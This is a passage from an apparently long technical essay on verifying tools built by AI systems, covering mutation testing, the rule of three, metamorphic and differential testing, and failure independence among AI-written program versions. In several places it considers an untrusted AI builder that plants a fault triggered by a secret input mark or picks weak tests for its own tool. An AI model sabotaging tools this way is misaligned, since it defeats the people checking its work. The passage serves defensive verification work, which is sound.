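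They believe a large early improvement in the validation score came from "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happened to suit the score. They reduced the problem by training each design with several seeds during the search. They also recommend starting with short searches and tracking measures that the search does not optimise.

The final probe was still better than the original, though by less than the validation curve suggested. In the main comparison, the weighted test error fell from 3.53 to 2.53 per cent, a reduction of 28 per cent. Under the weighting used in the search, the final probe closed about half the gap to a perfect score. Luck may not explain all of the difference between the validation and test results, since the researchers changed the weighting and retrained the probes between the two.

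To give every design the same chance of a lucky seed, they trained each one with 100 seeds, then repeatedly simulated picking the seed with the lowest validation error and compared the winners on the test data. AlphaEvolve's probe beat the original attention probe in more than 96 per cent of these comparisons and tied with the best-supported design by the human researchers. Choosing the best of 100 seeds instead of a typical one lowered the test error by a median of 0.003, whereas replacing a simple linear probe with the best design lowered it by about 0.039.

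The test was not entirely held out, however, because AlphaEvolve received feedback during the search on some very long prompts, which the rest of the study used only for final evaluation. The largest gain was on this kind of prompt, where the original probe missed 88 per cent of hidden attacks and AlphaEvolve's missed 5 per cent. Kramár and colleagues doubt that the feedback distorted the results much, because the design also worked well on a different model with different data. The gain is too large to be noise, but an outside tester would want to confirm its size on new long prompts.

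### Seeding faults

Someone who receives a tool and its tests can find out how much the tests catch by breaking the tool on purpose. Mutation testing does this by making many copies of the code, each with one small change, and running the tests on every copy. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) defines the standard terms. A changed copy is a mutant, and the tests kill it if its output differs from the original program's. Otherwise, it survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

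For an SAE, one mutant might skip subtracting the fixed offset and another might keep one latent too few. If the tests kill 45 of 60 mutants, the score is 0.75, and the 15 survivors show where the tests are weak. Someone has to inspect the survivors, because some changes don't affect behaviour and no test could catch them. Chanin's shuffled decoder is in effect a mutant, and it survived three of the six tests in the table. The verifiers that Zhou and colleagues broke on purpose are another example.

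Mutation scores are more informative than coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, because a test can run a line without checking that its result is right (*MIST-RL*, 2026). The number of tests is not a good guide either. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found almost no relation between a suite's size and its mutation score. In one set of comparisons, every correlation was between −0.11 and 0.10, although an earlier study by Inozemtseva and Holmes had found a strong positive correlation. So an AI builder that supplies 2,000 tests may have checked its tool no better than one that supplies 200.

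The tester should choose the mutants and keep them private, because a builder that knows them can write tests to catch exactly those faults. Mutants are small changes to the code, so they resemble careless mistakes more than sabotage. A high mutation score is therefore better evidence that the tests would catch accidental errors than that they would catch deliberately hidden ones.

### When no test fails

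Suppose a tool passes n independent random tests. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

If a tool passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, a result known as the rule of three. A bound of 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

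The rule assumes that the tests detect every failure. If they detect only a share c of failures, the bound becomes 3/(cn). With a mutation score of 0.75, 300 clean tests give a bound of 1.3 per cent instead of 1, provided real faults are as easy to catch as the mutants. The bound also applies to the overall mix of inputs. If the 300 tests include 30 of a particular kind, the bound for that kind is about 10 per cent. If the builder repaired its tool in response to these tests, the results no longer count as a fresh sample.

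Most importantly, the bound holds only for inputs like those tested. If the tester freezes the tool and then draws test inputs at random from real use, the builder can't easily make the tool fail on common inputs without being noticed. But the tests would still miss a fault triggered only by a secret mark in the input. The tester can demonstrate this by seeding such a fault and rerunning the random tests, which will almost certainly all pass.

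## Metamorphic testing: checking how outputs must change

For most real inputs, nobody knows the right output, which software testers call the test oracle problem. Planted features and compiled models avoid it, but only on data and models the tester built. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) suggests running the program on several related inputs and checking whether the outputs are consistent with one another.

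One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It reports that the shortest route from c to a has length 34, which is hard to confirm in a large network. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from a to c must also have length 34. And if the reported route passes through b, the shortest distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. Running the program on these other pairs of points exposes a faulty line in its code, even though the tester does not know the true distance.

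A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a tool's output must change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines it as a necessary property of the program f over several inputs and their outputs. With two inputs, it has the form R(x, x′, f(x), f(x′)), where x is the source input and x′ is the follow-up input made from it. If the outputs break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, but both can be wrong without breaking it.

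### The procedure

The tester first writes down relations that follow from what the tool is supposed to compute. These should not come from the builder's code, because they would then repeat any misunderstanding in it. The builder's tests are a doubtful source for the same reason. *MR Scout* (2025) automatically extracts relations from developers' existing tests, which saves work if the developers understood the task, but an untrusted builder may not have.

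Next, the tester collects source inputs, transforms each one, and runs the frozen tool on both the original and the transformed input. Source inputs can come from real use because the tester doesn't need to know the correct answers for them. Chen and colleagues recommend continuing the checks after a program goes into service.

The tester then has to find the cause of each violation. The tool may be wrong, but the program that transforms the inputs may also have a bug, the relation may be false, or the outputs may differ only because of rounding or randomness. Running the tool twice on the same input shows how much random variation to expect. Reducing the input to the smallest one that still causes the violation makes the other explanations easier to check.

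Some violations are also less serious than others. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, explains that many program verifiers rely on SMT solvers, which determine whether a logical formula is true for some values of its variables. Renaming a variable can make such a verifier time out on a program it had just verified. The timeout is a nuisance, but the verifier has not accepted anything false.

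A false rejection can still help a tester find a false acceptance. Donaldson's group built Equifuzz, which gives commercial equivalence checkers pairs of hardware designs that are equivalent by construction. When a checker wrongly reported that two designs differed, its counterexample often contained the incorrect value it had calculated for one of them. The testers could then run the checker on the false claim that the design produced that value, to see if it would accept it. Equifuzz found several bugs of both kinds in major commercial checkers.

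### Relations for each kind of tool

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another and measures how much the model's output changes. If the two inputs are the same, the tool replaces the activation with itself, so the effect must be zero apart from rounding. A larger effect could mean the tool reads from one layer and writes to the next, or that it is off by one token.

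To test a circuit finder, the tester can add an attention head to the model and set the head's output weights to zero. The head may attend to exactly the tokens that matter for the task, but nothing it computes can reach the output. The tool must report the same circuit as before, without the new head. Letting the head write to a dimension that no later component reads is not enough, because most language models rescale the whole activation vector before each layer. A large number in the unused dimension would shrink all the others and so affect the output.

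The relation for an SAE involves rotating the activations. An ordinary SAE computes its latents as

z = max(0, W(h − b) + c)

where h is the activation vector, W holds the encoder's weights, b is the fixed offset and c adjusts each latent's firing threshold. Let R be a rotation, so that RᵀR = I. The tester replaces h with Rh, b with Rb and W with WRᵀ. The part inside the maximum becomes

WRᵀ(Rh − Rb) + c = W(h − b) + c

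so every latent must keep its value. For example, with b and c set to zero, an activation of (3, 4) and encoder weights of (0.6, 0.8) give 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. A quarter turn changes them to (−4, 3) and (−0.8, 0.6), which give 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. The relation also holds for the encoder Claude designed, because the reconstruction error that it feeds back rotates with everything else. But it applies only to an SAE whose weights are already fixed. Retraining on rotated activations can produce different latents, partly because Adam, a common training algorithm, adjusts each coordinate separately.

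A proof that a neural network is safe within a radius of 0.03 also covers every input within 0.02. If the verifier then finds a valid counterexample within 0.02, the proof was wrong. An answer of "unknown" at 0.02 would be odd but not unsound. The tester can also rewrite the network without changing what it computes. For example, a layer that averages small patches of an image can be replaced with a convolution, which applies the same weights to every patch, by making those weights equal. Comparing the verifier's bounds for the two versions might have exposed the auto_LiRPA bug in averaging layers without any planted counterexamples.

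Renaming a bound variable, a placeholder such as n in "for every n, n + 0 = n", must not change a proof checker's verdict. A Lean kernel can pass this test easily because Lean identifies bound variables by position and keeps their names only for display. Adding an unused lemma, or reordering lemmas that do not depend on one another, may test more of the checker's code.

### Equivalent programs

Compilers provide some of the strongest evidence that the method finds real bugs. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, tested them with pairs of programs that behave identically on chosen inputs. If P is the original program, Q is a variant and I is the set of inputs, then P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I. Their tool, Orion, works in four steps:

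1. Compile P without optimisation, run it on the inputs, and record its outputs and which lines ran.
2. Make variants by randomly deleting statements that never ran.
3. Compile each variant at several optimisation levels and run it on the same inputs.
4. Report any output that differs from the original.

The deleted statements can't affect the outputs on these inputs. But a compiler has to produce code that works on all inputs, so it compiles each variant differently. In one case, deleting a few unused statements made a function small enough for Clang to copy it into the code that called it. Two optimisations then conflicted, and the compiled program was wrong.

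In eleven months, the researchers filed 195 bug reports for the compilers GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 as separate bugs and had fixed 110 by March 2014. Of the 147, 95 made the compiler silently produce wrong code, 33 crashed it and 19 made it slow or hang. None of the original programs had triggered a bug. However, all but four of the reports began with programs from Csmith, an existing random C code generator, so the method depended on a good supply of source inputs. Orion found no bugs in the formally verified parts of the CompCert compiler, though the researchers tested CompCert less.

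*Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (Sun, 2016) describes a successor that also changes code that runs. The successor found 168 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM in 13 months. According to Su's talk *EMI Testing*, the project found more than 1,000 bugs in total over three years.

### Semantic fusion

An SMT solver that wrongly reports a formula as unsatisfiable, meaning that no values make it true, can lead a program verifier to approve a faulty program. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, test solvers by combining two formulas with the same known answer into a harder formula that must also have that answer. Suppose the two formulas are

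x > 0 and x > 1
y < 0 and y < 1

Both are satisfiable, for instance with x = 2 and y = −1. The method introduces a new variable z, intended to equal x + y, so x can be rewritten as z − y and y as z − x. Replacing one occurrence of each gives

x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

Setting z = 2 + (−1) = 1 satisfies all four conditions. A solver that reports this formula as unsatisfiable is therefore wrong.

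Two unsatisfiable formulas need more care. Take "x > 0 and x < 0" and "y ≠ y". If the tester joins them with "and" and makes similar replacements, the result can be

x > 0 and z − y < 0 and z − x ≠ y

which x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0 satisfy. The replacements work only if z really equals x + y, and nothing in the new formula requires that. Winterer and colleagues therefore add z = x + y as a condition. They also join the formulas with "or", which is likely to make the solver work harder. They prove that the fused formula keeps the right answer in both the satisfiable and the unsatisfiable case.

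In four months, the researchers reported 57 bugs in two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4. Developers confirmed 45 and fixed 41, and 29 of the confirmed bugs involved wrong answers. Both solvers were over a decade old and had large test suites. The project's site, testsmt, now lists 463 soundness bugs in Z3, CVC4 and CVC4's successor, found with several related methods. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an AI-built solver with no human-written code, and fusion could test it without anyone reading that code.

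### Program verifiers, static analysers and proof checkers

In *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers*, Chen and Furia (2018) start with a program that passes verification and generate many simple variants, for example by reordering independent declarations. A verifier that rejects a variant is too sensitive to irrelevant details. The method finds false rejections, but it can't reveal a verifier that accepts faulty programs, because every variant is correct.

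*StaAgent* (2025) applies the idea to static analysers, which look for faults in code without running it. AI agents write a program and a variant of it, and the analyser should give the same result for both. The study found 22 distinct bugs in the analyser SpotBugs that made it flag the original but miss the variant, and 6 bugs of a second type. *Checkification* (2025) instead compares an analyser's results with what happens when the program runs. If the analyser reports that a value is always positive, one run with a negative value refutes it. This method exposed many bugs in the analyser CiaoPP, and its developers have confirmed or fixed most of them.

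For proof checkers, the recent evidence comes mainly from other kinds of testing. *Keel* (2026) presents a formally verified checker for use inside an operating system, and reports tests of an earlier checker, BCF, on certificates altered by flipping raw bytes or replacing whole terms or proof steps. These tests exposed five of the bugs the paper lists, including two that no other method had found. They looked for crashes, memory errors and very long runs, which are wrong for any input, so they needed no relation between outputs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three soundness issues that OpenAI had found through adversarial testing by AI. An agent turned one of them into two proofs of a contradiction. A checker must never accept a proof of a contradiction, so the right answer was again known. These bugs show that proof checkers need testing, but not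 how many of the bugs metamorphic relations would have caught.

### The input-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used a metamorphic relation to test saliency maps. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a copy for images whose pixel values were all lower by 1, and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. If w is a neuron's weights, b₁ its original bias and m the shift, the new bias is

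b₂ = b₁ − w·m

The networks compute the same thing from the first layer on, so one gives the same answer for an image as the other gives for the shifted version. A saliency method should therefore highlight the same pixels in both cases.

A network with one pixel and one weight shows how a method can fail. It outputs 2x, so when x = 1 the output is 2. A method that multiplies the gradient by the input gives the pixel a score of 2 × 1 = 2. If the input is shifted by −1, the pixel becomes 0, and a new network that computes 2x + 2 still outputs 2. The score is now 2 × 0 = 0, although the pixel contributes to the decision exactly as before.

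Kindermans and colleagues tested five variants of attribution methods, which divide a network's output among the pixels. Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and layer-wise relevance propagation failed when the researchers shifted the pixels by a constant. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline passed that test, but failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern. PatternAttribution passed both tests. The researchers could also choose a shift that made gradient times input highlight a hand-drawn cat, which suggests how a dishonest builder might exploit this weakness.

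Whether integrated gradients is at fault depends on what the user expects. The method explains the difference between an image and a baseline. If the tester shifts the baseline along with the image, the difference stays the same and so does the map. A baseline of zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one, so leaving it at zero arguably changes the comparison being explained. But a user who changes the encoding without changing the baseline will still get a different explanation of the same decision.

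Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. Their maps depend only on the network's weights and on which neurons are active, and the shift leaves both unchanged. But guided backpropagation was also the method whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. A tool that barely responds to the network can easily pass a test that only requires its output to stay the same when nothing relevant has changed.

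### Faults that satisfy the relations

A tool that always gives the same answer satisfies many relations. A proof checker that rejects everything gives the same verdict after any renaming, and a circuit finder that always returns an empty circuit never includes the disconnected head. Metamorphic tests can also miss consistent errors. If the route program doubled every distance, the return trip would still match the outward trip, and the two parts would still add up to the whole.

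The rotation test would have missed the bug in Claude's SAE experiment. The new code was not running, so the old encoder was still producing the latents, and the old encoder also satisfies the relation the test checks.

The remedy is to include relations that require the output to change in a known way. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a faulty program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly finds 25 in sixth place. Follow-up searches for the neighbouring values, 18 and 40, must return fifth and seventh place, but the program reports both as missing.

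Activation patching has a similar relation. If the tester replaces everything one layer passes on, at every token, with the values from another input of the same length, the model must produce the same output as it does on that other input. The tool's reported effect must then equal the full difference between the two original outputs. The table shows how tests of this relation and the two described earlier would turn out for four faults in a patching tool.

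| Fault | Replace with itself | Replace a whole layer | Patch a disconnected head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports zero effect | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Doubles every effect | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Writes to the next layer | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Patches head 3 when asked for head 5 | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The whole-layer test replaces every head, so it does not detect the last fault. If the tester disconnects head 5, that head's effect must be zero, but the faulty tool reports the effect of head 3 instead.

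A tester can check a program verifier by changing the specification. In *Testing Dafny*, Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022) gave the verifier for the programming language Dafny some specifications that a program satisfied and others that it violated. Accepting a violated specification is a soundness bug. Similarly, if a proof checker accepts a proof of "2 + 2 = 4", it must reject the same proof when the tester changes the statement to "2 + 2 = 5". Cryptographic code allows the same kind of check. *Finding Bugs and Features Using Cryptographically-Informed Functional Testing* (Fenzi, Gilcher and Virdia, 2026) includes tests of whether particular input bits contribute to the output.

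*ARGUZZ* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2026) shows how much such a change can add. It tests zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a short cryptographic proof that they ran it correctly. ARGUZZ generates equivalent calculations, such as the remainders of a / (b + c) and a / ((c + 0) + b), and checks that they agree. With a = 7, b = 3 and c = 2, both correctly gave 2 on the system RISC Zero. ARGUZZ then interfered with the machine so that one calculation divided 7 by 7 and gave 0. The verifier should have rejected the resulting proof but accepted it. In effect, anyone could have proved that 7 divided by 5 leaves no remainder. RISC Zero had already passed security audits, and its developers paid a $50,000 bounty for the bug. ARGUZZ found 11 bugs, including three soundness bugs, across three of the six systems tested.

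Testers can also measure how much the two runs in a pair differ. If both runs use a piece of code in the same way, an error there may affect both outputs equally. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) therefore measures the code on which the runs differ. That code overlapped with the eventual fixes for 50 of 64 bugs. In a case study on database systems, guiding the search for test inputs with this measure found 41 per cent more bugs than guiding it with ordinary code coverage.

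### Relations proposed by an AI

Finding good relations takes knowledge of the subject. An AI can suggest them, but its output needs checking. In *StaAgent*, the model DeepSeek sometimes repaired the fault in a program while writing a supposedly equivalent variant. The analyser then rightly flagged only the original, but the test counted this as an analyser error. MATS, a research programme, describes an agent that inferred general properties of Python packages and found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, but its researchers validated the findings extensively by hand before reporting them.

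A relation that looks obvious can be false. "For every x, there is a y greater than x" is true of the whole numbers, but renaming y to x gives "for every x, there is an x greater than x", which is false. A correct checker would reject the old proof of this new statement, and a careless tester would blame the checker. The new name must not already appear in the statement.

Donaldson compares the claim that a transformation preserves a program's meaning to a small theorem about the programming language. Where possible, the tester should prove that theorem, as Winterer and colleagues did for fusion. Otherwise, testing the relation on an established tool gives some protection, because a violation there suggests that the relation may be wrong.

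A relation that is true but too weak is harder to notice than a false one because it causes no alarms for anyone to investigate. An AI builder that proposes the relations for its own tool can choose ones the tool already satisfies, even without intending to deceive anyone. The tester should therefore write the relations independently, keep some of them private, and run them on deliberately broken copies of the tool to see which faults they catch.

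### What must still be trusted

If 3,000 randomly chosen pairs produce no violations, the rule of three puts the violation rate below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This does not bound the error rate, because a consistently wrong tool could get all 6,000 answers wrong without violating a relation. The tester also has to trust the reasoning behind the relations, the program that transforms the inputs, the allowance for rounding and the choice of source inputs.

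Random test pairs rarely expose a dishonest builder's secret mark, because they almost never contain it. Testing each real input as it arrives can work better, because an attacker has to put the mark in that input to use it. Suppose a proof checker accepts even invalid proofs if they contain a certain variable name. If the tester also submits a copy of such a proof with every variable renamed, the copy loses the mark and the checker rejects it. But the attacker could instead hide the mark in the proof's structure, which renaming doesn't change, and the checker would accept both copies.

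## Building the tool again and comparing outputs

A route program that doubles every distance can pass the metamorphic tests described earlier but would disagree with a correct route program on almost every input. Differential testing looks for such disagreements by running two or more tools on the same inputs. Each tool acts as a test oracle for the others, so nobody needs to know the right answers beforehand. The main obstacle used to be the work of writing a second tool. AI systems have greatly reduced that work, but a second AI may repeat the first one's mistakes.

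### Writing and running a second version

As with metamorphic relations, the second author should work from the specification alone, not from the first builder's code, tests or report. If the specification leaves out something the second author needs, the tester should add it in writing. The first builder must have settled the same point, perhaps without telling anyone.

The tester then generates inputs for which the specification allows only one correct output, runs both versions on them and compares the results. For numerical outputs, the tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference could come from rounding. When the versions disagree, the tester reduces the input as in metamorphic testing.

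Finally, someone settles each disagreement by hand, using the specification to work out the correct answer. Either version may be wrong, and so may the program that generates the inputs. Repairs should follow the specification. If an AI instead adjusts the second version until its outputs match the first version's, it will copy the first version's errors. If the specification allows both answers, it needs changing too.

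### Csmith and the C compilers

A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run. Many teams have written one for the language C, and *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested these compilers by comparing them with each other. The researchers' tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. A script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares a checksum of the program's variables. If one compiler out of three gives a different checksum, it is probably the one with the bug. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including one in a version of GCC that made 1 compare as greater than 255. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

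Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding programs with more than one meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed integer overflow, for which it allows any result, so two correct compilers can give different results for the same program. Csmith therefore analyses the code as it generates it and adds run-time checks. It still has bugs. According to *Who Fuzzes the Fuzzer?*, its developers try to confirm by hand that each reduced program is valid before they report a compiler bug, and they find at least ten compiler bugs for every bug in Csmith.

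A less careful generator can reverse that ratio. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) reports that in early tests of XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs, simple differential testing produced far more false alarms than real bugs. Some false alarms came from inputs that made no sense for the operation, such as a negative number for a reciprocal square root. Others arose because adding floating-point numbers in a different order changes the rounding. The engineers thought even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate was enough to make developers ignore the reports.

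The majority result among the versions can suggest where to look for a bug, but it may be wrong. Cuoq (2011), in *How to waste a Friday evening*, describes a program analyser that disagreed with both GCC and Clang. GCC had miscompiled the program for a 32-bit machine, and its wrong result happened to match the correct 64-bit result. Clang gave the 64-bit result too, because Cuoq had forgotten the option that makes it compile for 32 bits. Cuoq spent the evening looking for a bug in the analyser, although its result was correct.

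### A C compiler written by Claude agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in early 2026. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel and passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The agents used GCC as their reference for the kernel. The kernel is a single huge program, so a failure did not show which files Claude's compiler had miscompiled. Carlini's script compiled a random selection of most files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it broke, the script could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled two particular files together, and finding those required a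 further search over pairs of files. A tester could use the same approach on an interpretability tool with several stages by replacing one stage at a time with the corresponding stage from the second version.

The high scores on existing test suites were weak evidence that Claude's compiler was correct. Regehr (2026), whose research group created Csmith, reports that the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 programs from YARPGen, a generator that can predict what its own programs should print. Regehr reduced each miscompiled YARPGen program to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, he found no further miscompilations in about 200,000 new YARPGen programs or about 200,000 from Csmith.

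The second result puts the miscompilation rate on Csmith programs below about 1.5 in 100,000 by the rule of three, down from 14 in 100. It is stronger evidence than the first result because Regehr had found the 11 bugs with YARPGen, and Csmith was not used in the repairs. The compiler proved repairable for the part of C that the two generators cover, although Regehr had thought it quite possible that it was too specialised to its original tests to be repaired. But the 2011 version of Csmith generated no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, and Regehr is sure that more bugs remain in code the generators cannot produce.

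Building a second version has since become much cheaper. In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had agents write another C compiler for $44.38 in model fees. The researchers compared it with Clang on 100 Csmith programs. At first it passed 61 and miscompiled six, and most of the rest did not compile. After repairs it passed 93, and the other seven ran out of time under both compilers. Because the researchers used the same 100 programs throughout, the final score is weak evidence of how the compiler would perform on new ones.

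### A Lean copy of CPython

A second version can also help when there is no specification. Python has a reference manual, but in practice the language is defined by the behaviour of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython's functions in Lean, line by line. They ran each copy beside real Python on at least 50,000 tricky inputs and treated any disagreement as a fault in the copy. An agent then proved statements about the copy, and a second agent looked for faults in the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the accepted work covered about 16 per cent of CPython.

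Because the agents copied the original code, agreement shows that the copy is faithful, not that Python is right, since a faithful copy has the same bugs. The proofs exposed these bugs because an agent trying to prove what a function should always do has to consider every odd case. The project produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs let ordinary code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

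The proofs also needed checking. In the first attempt, fewer than half of the functions a reviewer examined passed, mostly because the agents had proved things that were true but useless. For example, the statement "If this function returns a number, the number is at least zero" is also true of a function that always crashes. The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could satisfy the same statement.

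Testing the copies did not catch every error either. The copy of Python's fast JSON encoder, which turns data into text, assumed that memory requests always succeed. Inputs of ordinary size would not reveal this error, which led to a valid proof of a false statement about real Python. Andrews and Zhang therefore also run every accepted statement against Python itself.

### Failures that separate versions share

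Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. If other tools behaved like this, agreement between two versions would be close to proof. Engineers once hoped so. In N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on a share p of inputs, and the failures are independent, the majority fails on

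3p² − 2p³

of them. With p at one in a thousand, that is about three in a million.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometry.

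The expected number of common failures is easy to calculate. Suppose two versions fail on Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests. If the failures are independent, the second version should fail on the same share of the first one's failures as of all tests, which is Fⱼ/T. The expected overlap is therefore

E = Fᵢ Fⱼ / T

If two versions fail independently, and each fails 400 of the same million tests, they should share 400 × 400 / 1,000,000 = 0.16 failures on average. One shared failure would be mildly surprising, and several would be strong evidence against independence.

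Common failures don't require any copying. Eckhardt and Lee gave the theoretical reason in 1985: some inputs are harder than others. If a randomly chosen version fails on input x with probability θ(x), two separately written versions both fail on a random input with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected if versions fail independently, and the second is positive whenever difficulty varies. Suppose 400 inputs in a million are hard enough that each version fails on half of them, while every version gets the rest right. Each version then has about 200 failures, and two versions share about 100, compared with the 0.04 expected under independence.

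In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an entrance test of 200 random cases. They ran these 48 versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of their own reference program. On 429 inputs, at least two versions failed together, compared with 115.36 expected if the versions failed independently. The gap was wider within a single language. Among the 13 Pascal versions, there were 419 such inputs, compared with 2.70 expected.

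Voting helped all the same, as a comparison with every possible group of three shows.

| | Single versions | Majority votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| With no failures | 27 (56%) | 11,844 (68%) |
| Mean failures | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

The fall in the mean overstates the benefit of voting. One very bad version, with 10,469 failures, contributes 218 of the mean's 387.44 failures, and the other two versions in a vote easily overrule it. Voting helped much less with the most common mistake, which occurred in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2), the circle through all three has a radius of 5, while a circle of radius 4 centred on (4, 0) is enough.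 If the permitted radius is 4.5, the faulty versions wrongly answer that the points don't fit.

The published totals suggest how widespread the mistake was. If 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs, 5,406 of the triples would contain at least two faulty versions, and the mean number of failures per triple would be 130.96, almost exactly the reported figure. On that reading, 38 per cent of single versions had the mistake, and the wrong answer would still win the majority vote in 31 per cent of triples. This would also explain how so many faulty versions passed the entrance test, since a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random cases.

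Investigating disagreements works better than taking a vote, because a single version that differs is enough to expose a mistake. If the tool under test is one of those 18, a second version drawn at random from the other 47 would share its mistake 36 per cent of the time, and two versions drawn this way would both share it only 13 per cent of the time. The tester also needs about 7,000 random inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 419 in a million.

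Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. They measured what fraction of the possible benefit voting delivered:

(reliability with voting − average reliability of one version) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of one version)

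Here, reliability is the share of problems on which a program, or a vote among several versions, passes every test. It rose from 0.88 with one version to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from one model, the percentages fell to 27% and 24%. Some of the shortfall would exist whoever wrote the programs, because the tests varied in difficulty. No combination was more reliable than the best single model.

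Counting shared failures can also understate how much the versions have in common. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same error of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Programs that fail on different test inputs may therefore still fail together on others.

The compilers Yang and colleagues tested probably did better because most of their bugs were in the stages that optimise code, where each compiler represents the program in its own way. The interceptor program's difficulties are in the specification, so every author faces them. Most of the 11 bugs Regehr found in Claude's compiler also came from difficulties in the specification, and were mistakes one would expect from somebody who had not read the C standard closely. For example, the compiler could treat the unsigned constant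 −8 as a negative number, when C requires 4,294,967,288. Another AI-written compiler could easily contain the same mistakes, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement between GCC and Clang.

### Agreement between interpretability methods

A tester can check the code of an interpretability tool by rebuilding it and comparing outputs, as with any other program. Two activation-patching programs, given the same model, inputs and component, should compute the same effect apart from rounding. To test the conclusion, researchers often run a different method on the same model, but the result is harder to interpret because the two methods may measure different things.

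Methods that explain a classifier's decision often disagree about which parts of the input mattered, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a network might take a single pixel as input and output the pixel's value x up to 1, and 1 for anything higher. If x = 2, gradient times input multiplies the slope at that point, which is 0, by 2 and gives the pixel a score of 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies the average slope between 0 and 2, which is ½, by 2 and gives a score of 1. The first score reflects that a small change to the pixel would have no effect, and the second that setting the pixel to zero would remove the whole output. The user has to decide which of these effects the explanation should measure.

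Methods can also agree because they make the same assumption. Suppose the network computes 1 − x, where x is the pixel's value, and the pixel is 0. Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's distance from zero, so both give a score of 0. But raising the pixel to 1 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Correct implementations of two different methods would agree that the pixel is irrelevant, because both methods treat zero as the absence of a signal.

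With circuit finders, the shared assumption may be in the data. ACDC and edge attribution patching both take replacement activations from a second prompt. If that prompt is the same sentence with different names, the components that detect that a name should come next will behave alike on both prompts, so both methods will tend to leave them out. In that case, changing the replacement prompts is a better check than changing the method.

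SAEs trained from different seeds disagree for another reason, which is that they can divide up the same part of activation space differently, as Gerasimov and colleagues found. Suppose one SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The first rebuilds the activation (1, 1) as

1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

and the second as

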